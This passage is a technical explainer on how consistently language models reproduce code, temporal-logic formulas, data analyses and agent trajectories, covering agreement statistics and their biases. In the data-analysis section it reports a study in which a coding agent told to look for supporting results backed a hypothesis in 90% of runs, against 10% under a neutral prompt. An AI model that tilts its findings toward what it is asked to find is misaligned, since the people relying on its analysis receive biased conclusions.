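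Song and colleagues compare the form of the code. They convert each program to a syntax tree, which shows how its expressions and statements fit together. They break the tree into small pieces, count how often each kind of piece occurs, and compare the two programs' frequencies. One of their scores is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. The score is 1 if the frequencies are identical and 0 if the programs have no pieces in common.

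One study ran three small models five times on each prompt. On a set of Python tasks, the average score for similarity of form was between 0.90 and 0.92 for all three. But one of them, Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, solved 37.3% of tasks with a single program and 51.7% with at least one of five. So on at least 14% of tasks, some of its programs must have passed the tests and others failed, even though their form was very similar on average.

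Programs with similar structure can return different results. The expressions a − b and b − a both contain one subtraction, one a and one b, so programs that differ only in this way get a perfect 1 under Song and colleagues' definition of their scores, even though one returns the negative of the other. Conversely, a program that adds up a list with a loop and one that calls a built-in function can return the same totals but have quite different trees.

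Song and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure equivalence of meaning or behaviour. A programmer who has to read and maintain the code may still care about its form, because a restructured version takes time to review even if its outputs are the same.

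## Logical formulas translated five times from the same requirement

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two always behave alike, but algorithms can do this for some simpler languages, such as linear temporal logic (LTL). Engineers use LTL to state what a system must do over time, so that software can check a design against it. Writing the formulas takes training, so researchers are testing whether language models can translate ordinary written requirements into them. In the August 2026 study *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate each of 15 requirements five times and measured how often the formulas matched.

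### One requirement, two formulas

An LTL formula describes a trace, which is an infinite sequence of moments. At each moment, every basic statement (called a proposition) is either true or false. The symbols ! (not), & (and), | (or) and -> (if-then) combine propositions, and four operators refer to time:

- X p: p is true at the next moment.
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p: p is true now and at every later moment.
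- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that.

Suppose the requirement is that an alarm must never sound during maintenance, with m standing for "maintenance is under way" and a for "the alarm is sounding". One translation is G(m -> !a), meaning that at every moment, if maintenance is under way, the alarm is silent. Another is !F(m & a), meaning that maintenance and the alarm never occur at the same moment. Exactly the same traces satisfy both formulas. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) calls this semantic equivalence, as opposed to syntactic equality, which requires the same symbols.

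A small change in form can also change the meaning. Without the G, the formula m -> !a restricts only the first moment, so a system could sound the alarm during maintenance that starts at the second moment. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 18 errors in which an expected temporal operator was missing.

### How software decides equivalence

Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies one without the other, that is, if no trace satisfies φ & !ψ or !φ & ψ. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks this with the software library Spot, which converts each combined formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that accepts a trace if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often while reading it. Such a trace exists only if some path from the start reaches a loop containing a marked state. The search for this loop always ends because there are finitely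 many states. A similar search on a general program might never end, because the program can pass through an unlimited number of states.

The equivalence check can be slow in the worst case. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) notes that deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. But formulas for single requirements are usually short, and Quansah and Bonnah ran Spot's equivalence check on 15 million formulas while building their system. Spot's online tool, described in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026), returns a trace on which two formulas differ, so an evaluator can judge whether the difference matters.

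Before comparing two formulas, the evaluator has to know which propositions correspond. If one run produces G(m -> !a) and another produces G(p -> !q), the evaluator must first establish that m and p both stand for maintenance. Quansah and Bonnah give their model a definition of every proposition along with the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own, and in some runs a model defined "connection unsuccessful" as a new proposition instead of negating "connection successful". Spot would treat the two as unrelated.

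### Which formulas counted as the same

Newcomb and Ochoa set out to measure how often a model gives the same formula, "defined as syntactic and semantic equivalence", but their rule compares only form. Two formulas matched if they were identical apart from the letters chosen for propositions and any redundant parentheses. They do not report using an equivalence checker. Under their rule, G(m -> !a) and !F(m & a) are different answers, even though they are logically equivalent.

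They judged correctness by meaning, though. They read all 450 formulas and accepted any that fitted the requirement, including those logically equivalent to their own translation but written differently. Each run was a separate session.

| Model | Correct on a single run | Correct at least once in five runs | Pairs of runs that match in form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
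| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of these 2025 models and the least consistent. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that consistency is unrelated to performance, but they also say that GPT 5.2 sometimes wrote equivalent formulas in different forms. Much of its apparent inconsistency probably comes from the comparison rule.

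The accuracy figures allow an estimate of how often two runs gave formulas with the same meaning. Only one set of counts fits GPT 5.2's rounded scores, including its 0.90 for being correct at least once in three runs. In that set, all five formulas were correct for 11 requirements, and the other four requirements had four, two, one and no correct formulas. If all correct formulas for a requirement are equivalent, between 78% and 91% of GPT 5.2's pairs had the same meaning, depending on how often its wrong formulas matched each other. Several sets of counts fit Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores, and the same calculation gives 69% to 84% across them. So GPT 5.2 was probably more repeatable in meaning, even though it scored far lower by form. The assumption that correct formulas are equivalent could fail for ambiguous requirements, which may have several correct translations with different meanings.

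*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing a model's formal queries with reference versions. 34.7% matched exactly, but 77.8% counted as correct after a language model checked for equivalence. Some users still need identical formulas because they are easier to audit.

### Five matching formulas can all be wrong

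An equivalence checker compares formulas with each other, not with the English requirement. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini translated it as G((a & !e & !h) -> X p), where a means that a certain control mode is active and p means that the override is permitted. The formula requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid the override when one does. If e is true, the "if" part is false, and LTL counts the whole if-then statement as true. A system that always permits the override would therefore satisfy the formula.

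Only 5 of the 30 formulas for this requirement were correct, and four of the six models never wrote a correct one. If a model wrote GPT 5-mini's formula five times, even a perfect equivalence check would show complete agreement.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate instructions into a version of temporal logic with time limits, sampling five formulas per instruction. They grouped the formulas using rewriting rules, such as ignoring the order of the two sides of an "and". When the five formulas did not all match, the translation was wrong 77.8% of the time. When they did all match, it was still wrong 37.5% of the time. These figures imply that for about 27% of all instructions, all five formulas matched but the translation was wrong.

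Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of unclear instructions. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, and agreement between runs cannot show which formula the writer intended.

### The pairwise agreement score

Newcomb and Ochoa's consistency score is the share of pairs of runs that match. If n runs fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then group k contains nₖ(nₖ − 1)/2 matching pairs, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total. The score is therefore

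C = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is an unbiased estimate of 1 − D, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any two independent runs match with probability 1 − D, so the expected share of matching pairs is also 1 − D. The pairs are not all independent, because some share a run, but this doesn't affect the expected share.

Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, traces the estimator to a 1949 letter by Simpson. With five runs, putting the observed shares into the formula for D instead of using this estimator would give a result 20% too low on average.

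The method also works for larger sets of runs. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (Gates, 2026) shows that the share of matching triples is an unbiased estimate of the chance that three runs all agree. An evaluator with eight runs of one model and three of another can therefore compare how often three runs of each model would all agree.

### Seven possible scores from five runs

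Five runs can split into groups in seven ways, each with its own score. The table's last column shows the probability of each split for a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1.

| Sizes of the groups | Matching pairs out of 10 | C | Probability in the 0.9/0.1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 59% |
| 4, 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 3, 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 8% |
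| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true value of 1 − D in this example is 0.82, but an estimate from five runs can never equal that. The estimate is 1 in 59% of experiments and 0.6 or less in the rest. It can't fall between 0.6 and 1 because a single run that differs from the other four creates a mismatch in four of the ten pairs. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define a similar score for reworded prompts, but they count two outputs as consistent if the distance between them is small enough. Two outputs can then each be consistent with a third but not with each other, so a score of 0.9 is possible.

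A score for a single requirement is therefore very rough. Tiffeau-Mayer's formula for its variance gives a standard deviation of 0.22 in the 0.9/0.1 example. Averaging over 15 such requirements would reduce this to about 0.06. If the real requirements were similar, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.67) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.62) could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2 (0.37) would be too large for that.

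In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the runs. Tiffeau-Mayer's unbiased estimate of the variance is zero when all five runs match, so in the example, the evaluator would report perfect agreement with no uncertainty 59% of the time. For very small samples, Tiffeau-Mayer suggests also calculating a cruder estimate and using the larger of the two, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32 for five matching runs. An upper confidence bound on D shows the remaining uncertainty more directly.

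### Correcting for chance agreement

In 1971, Joseph Fleiss published a statistic for measuring how well several raters agree when they sort items into categories. Its first step is to calculate the share of agreeing pairs for each item, and Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this is the same as C, with runs in place of raters. Fleiss' kappa then corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average of C over all the questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected if every answer were drawn at random from the pool of all answers to all questions. If category j makes up a share qⱼ of that pool, Pₑ = Σ qⱼ². Newcomb and Ochoa report only the uncorrected agreement.

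Correcting for chance agreement is useful when every question has the same possible labels and the evaluator wants to know whether the answers depend on the question. A model that answers yes or no by tossing a coin agrees with itself half the time, but its kappa is about zero. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used kappa for GPT-5's answers to 203 logic problems, with three runs per problem. When the model translated the problem into logic and proved the result in separate stages, all three answers matched on 71.9% of problems, and kappa was 0.71. If the remaining problems all split two to one, about 81% of pairs matched. With three equally common labels, a third of pairs would match by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.72, close to the reported 0.71. The disagreements came largely from the translation stage, where the same premise might become a claim about "some" things in one run and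 "all" things in another.

Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a model answers "Satisfied" with probability 0.95 and "Not satisfied" otherwise, whatever the question. Two runs would agree 90.5% of the time, but kappa would be about zero. The low kappa correctly reflects that the answers don't depend on the question, but a user who wants to know how often a second run would give the same answer needs the agreement rate.

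*Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. Kappa is normally 1 when agreement is complete. If both raters also give every model the same score, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the 0.00 for the second attribute must be a convention.

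Other corrections for chance agreement can move in the opposite direction from kappa. For two labels with shares q and 1 − q, kappa's chance term is q² + (1 − q)², while Gwet's AC1 uses 2q(1 − q). As q approaches one half, kappa's term falls and AC1's rises. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four systems that extracted information from company filings. Changing which documents were included raised kappa from 0.822 to 0.834 and lowered AC1 from 0.912 to 0.906.

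The correction has little meaning for repeated formulas, because the answer groups for one requirement do not recur in the next. With one requirement and five runs, kappa is −0.25 unless all five match, so it cannot distinguish a four-to-one split from five different answers. With 15 requirements that share no groups, the correction would lower Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 0.67 to about 0.65, and with more requirements it would shrink towards zero. The uncorrected C is the better score here because it estimates 1 − D for each requirement separately.

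## Data analyses repeated on the same data

Software can decide whether two temporal-logic formulas are equivalent, but not whether two data analyses are. An analysis turns a dataset into a cleaned table, then an estimate, then a claim, and two runs can match at one stage and differ at another. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same analysis many times and compared the outputs at each stage.

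### One analysis attempted 480 times

The data cover 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024. The models had to write Python code for five steps:

1. Combine the 12 yearly files into one.
2. Mark a record as a reappointment if the same person, position and organisation have appeared before.
3. Calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year.
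4. Fit a straight line that predicts this share from the number of appointments (a linear regression).
5. Draw a scatter plot with the line.

A model either received all five instructions in one prompt and wrote one script, or received them in five prompts and wrote five scripts. Six models, two prompting strategies, four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and ten runs of each combination make 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini doesn't accept a temperature setting, so it ran 40 times in the same configuration for each strategy.

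Cui and Alexander scored the runs in four ways:

- **Completion:** the code runs without errors and produces the expected files.
- **Concordance:** the output is identical, after rounding, to that of a human analyst.
- **Validity:** the output has the right columns and data types, and its values are in a possible range.
- **Consistency:** the output matches the most common output among the ten runs. The score is the share of runs that do.

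Only consistency compares the runs with each other, and it leaves out runs that produced no file. If four of ten runs produced identical files and the other six crashed, consistency would be 1.0. Counting all the crashes as one answer group would give a non-replicability (D) of 0.53, which is closer to what a user would experience.

The single prompt usually had the higher completion rate, because an error in one of five scripts stops all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed all runs with the single prompt and none with the five prompts, because it mishandled a file path at step 2 every time. Validity was high for almost all configurations, but consistency was not, even at temperature zero.

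Most of the differences came from preparing the data. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Others differed in how they broke ties when sorting or treated missing organisation names (1.5% of records). The instruction for step 2 also doesn't specify whether to keep the government's existing reappointment labels or rebuild the column from scratch. Rebuilding it finds fewer of the reappointments whose earlier appointment was before 2013. That may be one reason the models' reappointment rates were almost always lower than the human analyst's when the two differed.

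These choices affected the regression slopes, which formed clusters, some positive and some negative. But most of the t-statistics (the slope divided by its standard error) were near zero, and by convention only values beyond about 2 in either direction count as statistically significant. No five-prompt run reached that threshold, though a few single-prompt runs did. Most runs therefore supported the same conclusion, that the number of appointments doesn't clearly predict the reappointment rate, even though their slopes differed in size and sign.

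This was a single task, and unlike an agent, the models could not look at intermediate results and correct themselves. Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and reporting the spread of the results.

### What has to match

*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls two pieces of analysis code functionally equivalent if they produce the same result for the task. This definition doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as the same.

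Suppose five runs estimate how much a training course improves test scores. Their estimates of Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, are 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.31. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.20, and a run concludes that the course helps if the whole interval is above zero. The first two runs therefore find no clear effect, while the other three conclude that the course helps.

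The table shows the estimate of D under five definitions of a match. The last column repeats the calculation after lowering every estimate by 0.20, to −0.06, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.11.

| Two runs match if they have | D, original estimates | D, estimates lowered by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical estimates | 1 | 1 |
| Estimates within 0.05 of each other | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Estimates within 0.20 of each other | 0 | 0 |
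| The same sign | 0 | 0.6 |
| The same conclusion | 0.6 | 0 |

The original estimates all have the same sign but lead to different conclusions. The lowered estimates all lead to the same conclusion, since none of the five runs finds a clear effect, but two of them are negative. The New Brunswick regressions show a similar pattern.

Comparing conclusions can therefore be stricter or more lenient than comparing estimates. The runs with 0.18 and 0.21 are within 0.05 of each other but reach different conclusions, because only one interval includes zero. The runs with 0.21 and 0.31 reach the same conclusion but are 0.10 apart. Someone deciding whether the course works at all needs a repeatable conclusion, while someone calculating whether it is worth its price needs a repeatable estimate.

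Results must also be on the same scale before a tolerance is applied. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a London eye hospital. In five runs, the model reported that each extra letter a patient could read on an eye chart at the start multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.075. The published figure was 1.434 for every five extra letters. Since 1.075⁵ is about 1.436, the two results are practically the same.

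### Effect sizes and conclusions in published studies

*Automated Reproducibility Assessments in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) applied two of these definitions to 76 published studies. A language model analysed each study's original data in five independent runs. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took a majority vote on the conclusion. Seven studies yielded no usable estimate. For the others, the average was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d in 41% of cases, and the conclusion matched the published one in 96%. In an extension to 180 studies, these figures fell to 24% and 80%.

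A gap between the two figures is unsurprising because most of the published claims are that an effect exists in a particular direction, and many different effect sizes would support that.

Human reanalysts matched the effect size in 34% of cases and the conclusion in 74%. Another 24% of their reanalyses were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite. Comparing these figures with the model's probably favors the model, because the human figures appear to count individual reanalyses, while the model's answer was decided by majority vote. If a single run matched the published conclusion 80% of the time, a majority of five runs would match it 94% of the time.

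The figures also don't show how often two of the model's runs agreed with each other. Five runs with effect sizes of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 average 0.30, so they would count as recovering a published effect of 0.30, although no two are within 0.05 of each other. Similarly, if each run had an 80% chance of matching the published conclusion, there would be a 32% chance that only one of two runs matched it.

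In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between how often conclusions and exact numbers were reproduced. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Working from the written methods, Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but both reproduced the exact published numbers about 1% of the time or less. When given the original code, both agents reproduced all the published numbers.

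Many of the mismatches came from choices that the published study never described. For example, the income data used 999,996 to mean "no answer", and the agents had to decide how to handle those entries.

Alizadeh and colleagues also had each agent test the study's hypothesis in 20 separate runs. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, so it needed a rule for drawing one conclusion from them. With a neutral prompt, 10% of its runs supported the hypothesis, compared with 90% when it was instructed to look for supporting results, although the estimates hardly changed. The experiment shows that two runs can produce similar estimates but opposite conclusions, though it compared different prompts rather than reruns of the same one.

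### When several answers are defensible

If each input has only one correct output, disagreement between two programs sets a lower limit on their error rate. But many questions about data can reasonably be analysed in several ways that give different answers. In one experiment, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

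Analysts may estimate different quantities from the same data. Suppose 4 in 1,000 players in one group get a red card and 3 in 1,000 in another. One analyst might report the difference in risk, which is 0.001, and another the odds ratio, which is about 1.33. Both numbers are correct, but no sensible tolerance would match them. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, therefore fixed the estimand (the exact quantity to estimate) before comparing about 5,000 AI-run analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees.

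A second model checked each analysis for problems such as invented results or the wrong estimand and rejected a third of them, so some of the disagreement came from errors. But the analyses that passed still differed in the size of the effect, its direction and the conclusion. They made different choices, such as which variables to control for and how to combine survey years. The runs used four models and five prompts, two of which encouraged the model to look for support, so the results vary more than a user would see by rerunning one prompt.

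Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, came closer to simply repeating an analysis. They gave 150 Claude agents the same trading data for a US stock-market fund and the same six questions, one of which was how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the answers to the volume question spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the answers spanned at most 0.25 points.

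Trading volume can be measured in dollars or in shares, and neither choice is wrong. If the fund's price rises while the number of shares traded stays the same, only dollar volume grows. For the question about market efficiency, a similar choice changed the sign of the result. Agents that used autocorrelation could keep its sign or take its absolute value, and the median estimate was 1.6% a year with one choice and −0.6% with the other.

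D therefore depends on how precisely the question is worded as well as on the model. If half of a model's runs use dollars, half use shares, and the runs within each half match, D is 0.5. Adding "measured in shares" to the question could reduce D to zero. An evaluator who records each run's main choices can tell this kind of disagreement from random variation. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, much of the spread also came from differences between the two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, which tended to use different measures.

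It is hard to tell from a finished report whether an analysis is sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents assigned different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Even so, 86% of the reports passed AI review, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. The reviewers may have missed errors, or the analyses may all have been reasonable.

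Some findings depend much less on such choices. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tried alternative analyses on 579 findings from medical papers that AI agents had already reproduced. The alternatives had major effects on only 55 of them, or 9.5%.

### The same mistake every time

Runs can also agree for bad reasons. When Gao and Xiao let agents revise their work after seeing the five top-rated reports, the spread of their results shrank sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports.

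Independent runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems that read a scientist's lab notes and decide what to do with each instrument recording, such as keep it, flag it for review or cut it short. In one session with 22 recordings, three of the systems made the same choice about each recording in all five runs, so the estimate of D is zero for all three systems. The table compares their choices with the experts'. The counts in the last column are inferred from the study's other figures.

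| System | Cohen's kappa with the experts' labels | Recordings with the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the raw notes | 0.09 | 2 of 22 |
| Simplified instructions plus an automatic check | 0.00 | 20 of 22 |
| Full system | 1.00 | 22 of 22 |

Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement, so it is zero for the system that flagged every recording for review, even though flagging was right for 20 of the 22 recordings. The language model with the raw notes has a higher kappa but was wrong five times on each of 20 recordings.

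In the eye-hospital study, the same errors recurred in separate sessions. The researchers ran Claude in three modes (Chat, Code and Cowork), with three runs per mode for each type of prompt. When the prompt described only the aims of the analysis, all six Chat and Code runs selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the published 5,978. Each had used a strict inequality (such as > instead of ≥), which excludes cases exactly on the boundary. This could be called an unstated choice rather than a mistake, since the model had to work out the rule. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number.

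The next error is harder to excuse because the plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical formula, and explained why, but every completed run put it in. Four of the eight runs still got within 0.01 of the published result of 1.434, while the other four got between 1.22 and 1.26, so comparing estimates would have exposed the mistake in only half of the runs. The median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all the completed runs, with either type of prompt, so comparing only that number would have revealed neither problem.

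## Agents that reach the same outcome by different steps

Two data analyses can report the same number even though one contains a mistake. Differences in the steps matter more for agents, because an agent can change something in the world at each step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles orders. On one run it checks the stock and then charges the customer's card, and on another it charges the card first. Both runs complete the order, but if something interrupts the second run between those two steps, the customer may have paid for an item that isn't available.

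Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured whether agents repeat their outcomes, their steps and their use of resources. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran five times on every task from two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or code. A run succeeds if its short answer matches the reference answer.
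- **τ-bench** simulates customer service for an airline. A run succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the expected state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

The temperature was zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, so some of their variation probably comes from deliberate sampling. On τ-bench, the simulated customer's replies can vary too.

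### The outcome score

Write p for the probability that a run succeeds on a particular task. The outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 60%. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails on the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.04. An employer could give the first agent its 60 tasks and leave the rest to people, but couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

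With only two answer groups, success and failure, two runs disagree with probability D = 2p(1 − p), where D is non-replicability and p is the agent's success rate. The outcome score is (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 − 2D. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a D of 0.18 and a score of 0.64.

Two failed runs on τ-bench count as agreeing even if one refunded too much and the other cancelled the wrong flight, so the final databases may vary more between runs than the outcome scores do.

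### Why an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2

Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator replaces it with p̂, the share of the K runs that succeeded. This makes the score too high on average. The expected value of a square is the square of the expected value plus the variance. The quantity 2p̂ − 1 has an expected value of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p)/K, so

expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

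With p = 0.5 and K = 5, the first term is zero and the second is 0.2. We can check this by listing the outcomes. The five runs all agree with probability 1/16 and score 1. They split four to one with probability 5/16 and score 0.36, and they split three to two with probability 10/16 and score 0.04. The average score is 0.2.

| Chance of success (p) | True score | Expected, 2 runs | Expected, 3 runs | Expected, 5 runs | Expected, 10 runs |
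|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

An evaluator can remove the bias without the original data, as long as every task had the same number of runs:

corrected score = (K × reported score − 1) / (K − 1)

After correction, a reported score of 0.60 from five runs becomes 0.50. Estimating D from the share of disagreeing pairs and calculating 1 − 2D gives the same result. A single task can get a negative corrected score (−0.2 for a three-to-two split), but these values average out over many tasks.

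All the models in the study had five runs per task, so the bias shouldn't change their expected order on this score. But it shrinks the expected gaps between them by a fifth, and it means the scores can't be compared with those from a study that used a different number of runs.

### The mistake in the preprint

An earlier preprint used a different formula, which divided the sample variance of a task's outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the result from 1. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers who spotted the mistake. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that accompanies the study, describes the earlier formula.

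The sample variance of K successes and failures is K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, the ratio of the sample variance to p̂(1 − p̂) is therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed outcomes, whether the split is four to one or three to two. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives −0.25, which the evaluator replaced with zero. A task where all five runs agreed scored 1. The old score was thus the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, which is the total agreement rate applied to success and failure.

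Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page shows such a score, 0.538, for τ-bench. This equals 14/26, so the model's five runs presumably all agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. The corrected formula would give between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the runs split on the other 12. Removing the bias from having only five runs would lower that range to 0.45–0.63.

### Comparing the steps

Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps of each pair of runs in two ways, then average over the pairs and tasks:

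- **Action mix:** calculate what share of each run's actions were of each type, such as searching or running code. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. Order doesn't matter.
- **Action order:** count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of actions into the other (the Levenshtein distance). Divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract from 1.

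Suppose an airline agent handles the same refund request three times and pays the right amount each time. In run A, it verifies the customer's identity, looks up the booking, looks up the fare rules and pays the refund. In run B, it does the two lookups in the opposite order. In run C, it follows the same steps as in run A but skips the identity check.

| Pair of runs | Difference | Mix score | Order score |
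|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Lookups swapped | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A and C | Identity check missing | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| B and C | Both | 0.86 | 0.50 |

A is more similar to C than to B on the order score, even though B only swaps two lookups, which is harmless, while C skips the identity check, which could let an impostor collect the refund. This happens because Levenshtein distance gives every action equal weight. Swapping two neighbouring actions usually takes two edits, while leaving out an action takes one.

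In the experiments, agents scored substantially higher for action mix than for action order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when". They conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. The researchers see this variation as a limitation in planning.

However, the formulas guarantee the direction of this gap, so only its size can support that conclusion. Making two sequences identical takes at least as many edits as making their actions match in number and type. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed the share of actions that those edits would change, so the mix score is never lower than the order score.

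The methodology page describes a stricter mix score, which uses the square root of the divergence and compares only successful runs. This score can be lower than the order score. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) still scored 0.845 for mix and 0.731 for order on τ-bench, which supports the pattern for at least that model if the page's formulas produced those scores. Shuffling the actions within each run and recalculating the order score would be a more direct test. If the real score were barely higher than the shuffled one, the agent would have no stable order.

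### Comparing the cost

Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is

exp(−average CV)

The score is 0.90 if the standard deviation is 10% of the average, 0.61 at 50% and 0.37 at 100%. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) scored 0.768 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26% of the average. Resource use varied more on GAIA, where agents have to deal with changing web pages.

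This score uses only successful runs according to the paper's appendix, but all runs according to the methodology page. The choice could change the score a lot, because a failed run might stop early or continue until the time limit.

Better models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports an overall consistency, weighting outcomes, steps and resources equally, of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

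### When the path is part of the function

In the refund example, the final database is the same after all three runs, so D is zero for someone who needs only the correct refund. An auditor who requires an identity check before any refund would put A and B in one group and C in another. Two of the three pairs would then disagree, so the estimated D would be 0.67. Requiring exactly the same sequence of steps would raise it to 1.

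The steps are part of the function in at least three situations:

- **Audit:** someone has to show that the agent followed a procedure. Skipping the identity check breaks the rules even if the caller turns out to be the account holder.
- **Cost:** the user pays for each step. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes it hard to set a budget.
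- **Side effects:** a step changes something before the task is finished, such as charging a card. An interruption can then leave different results depending on the order.

Most differences in the order of an agent's steps may be irrelevant. Two lookups that only read data can usually happen in either order. An evaluator could write down the ordering constraints that matter, such as "check the stock before charging the card", and group runs by which constraints they satisfy. This takes more work than calculating an edit distance, but it wouldn't penalise harmless reordering.

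For a GAIA question, the user often needs only the final answer. Varying the steps can be useful, since an agent that tries different approaches may handle obstacles better or find a more efficient solution. Rabanser and colleagues let evaluators who value this flexibility leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score.

### pass^k: the chance that every run succeeds

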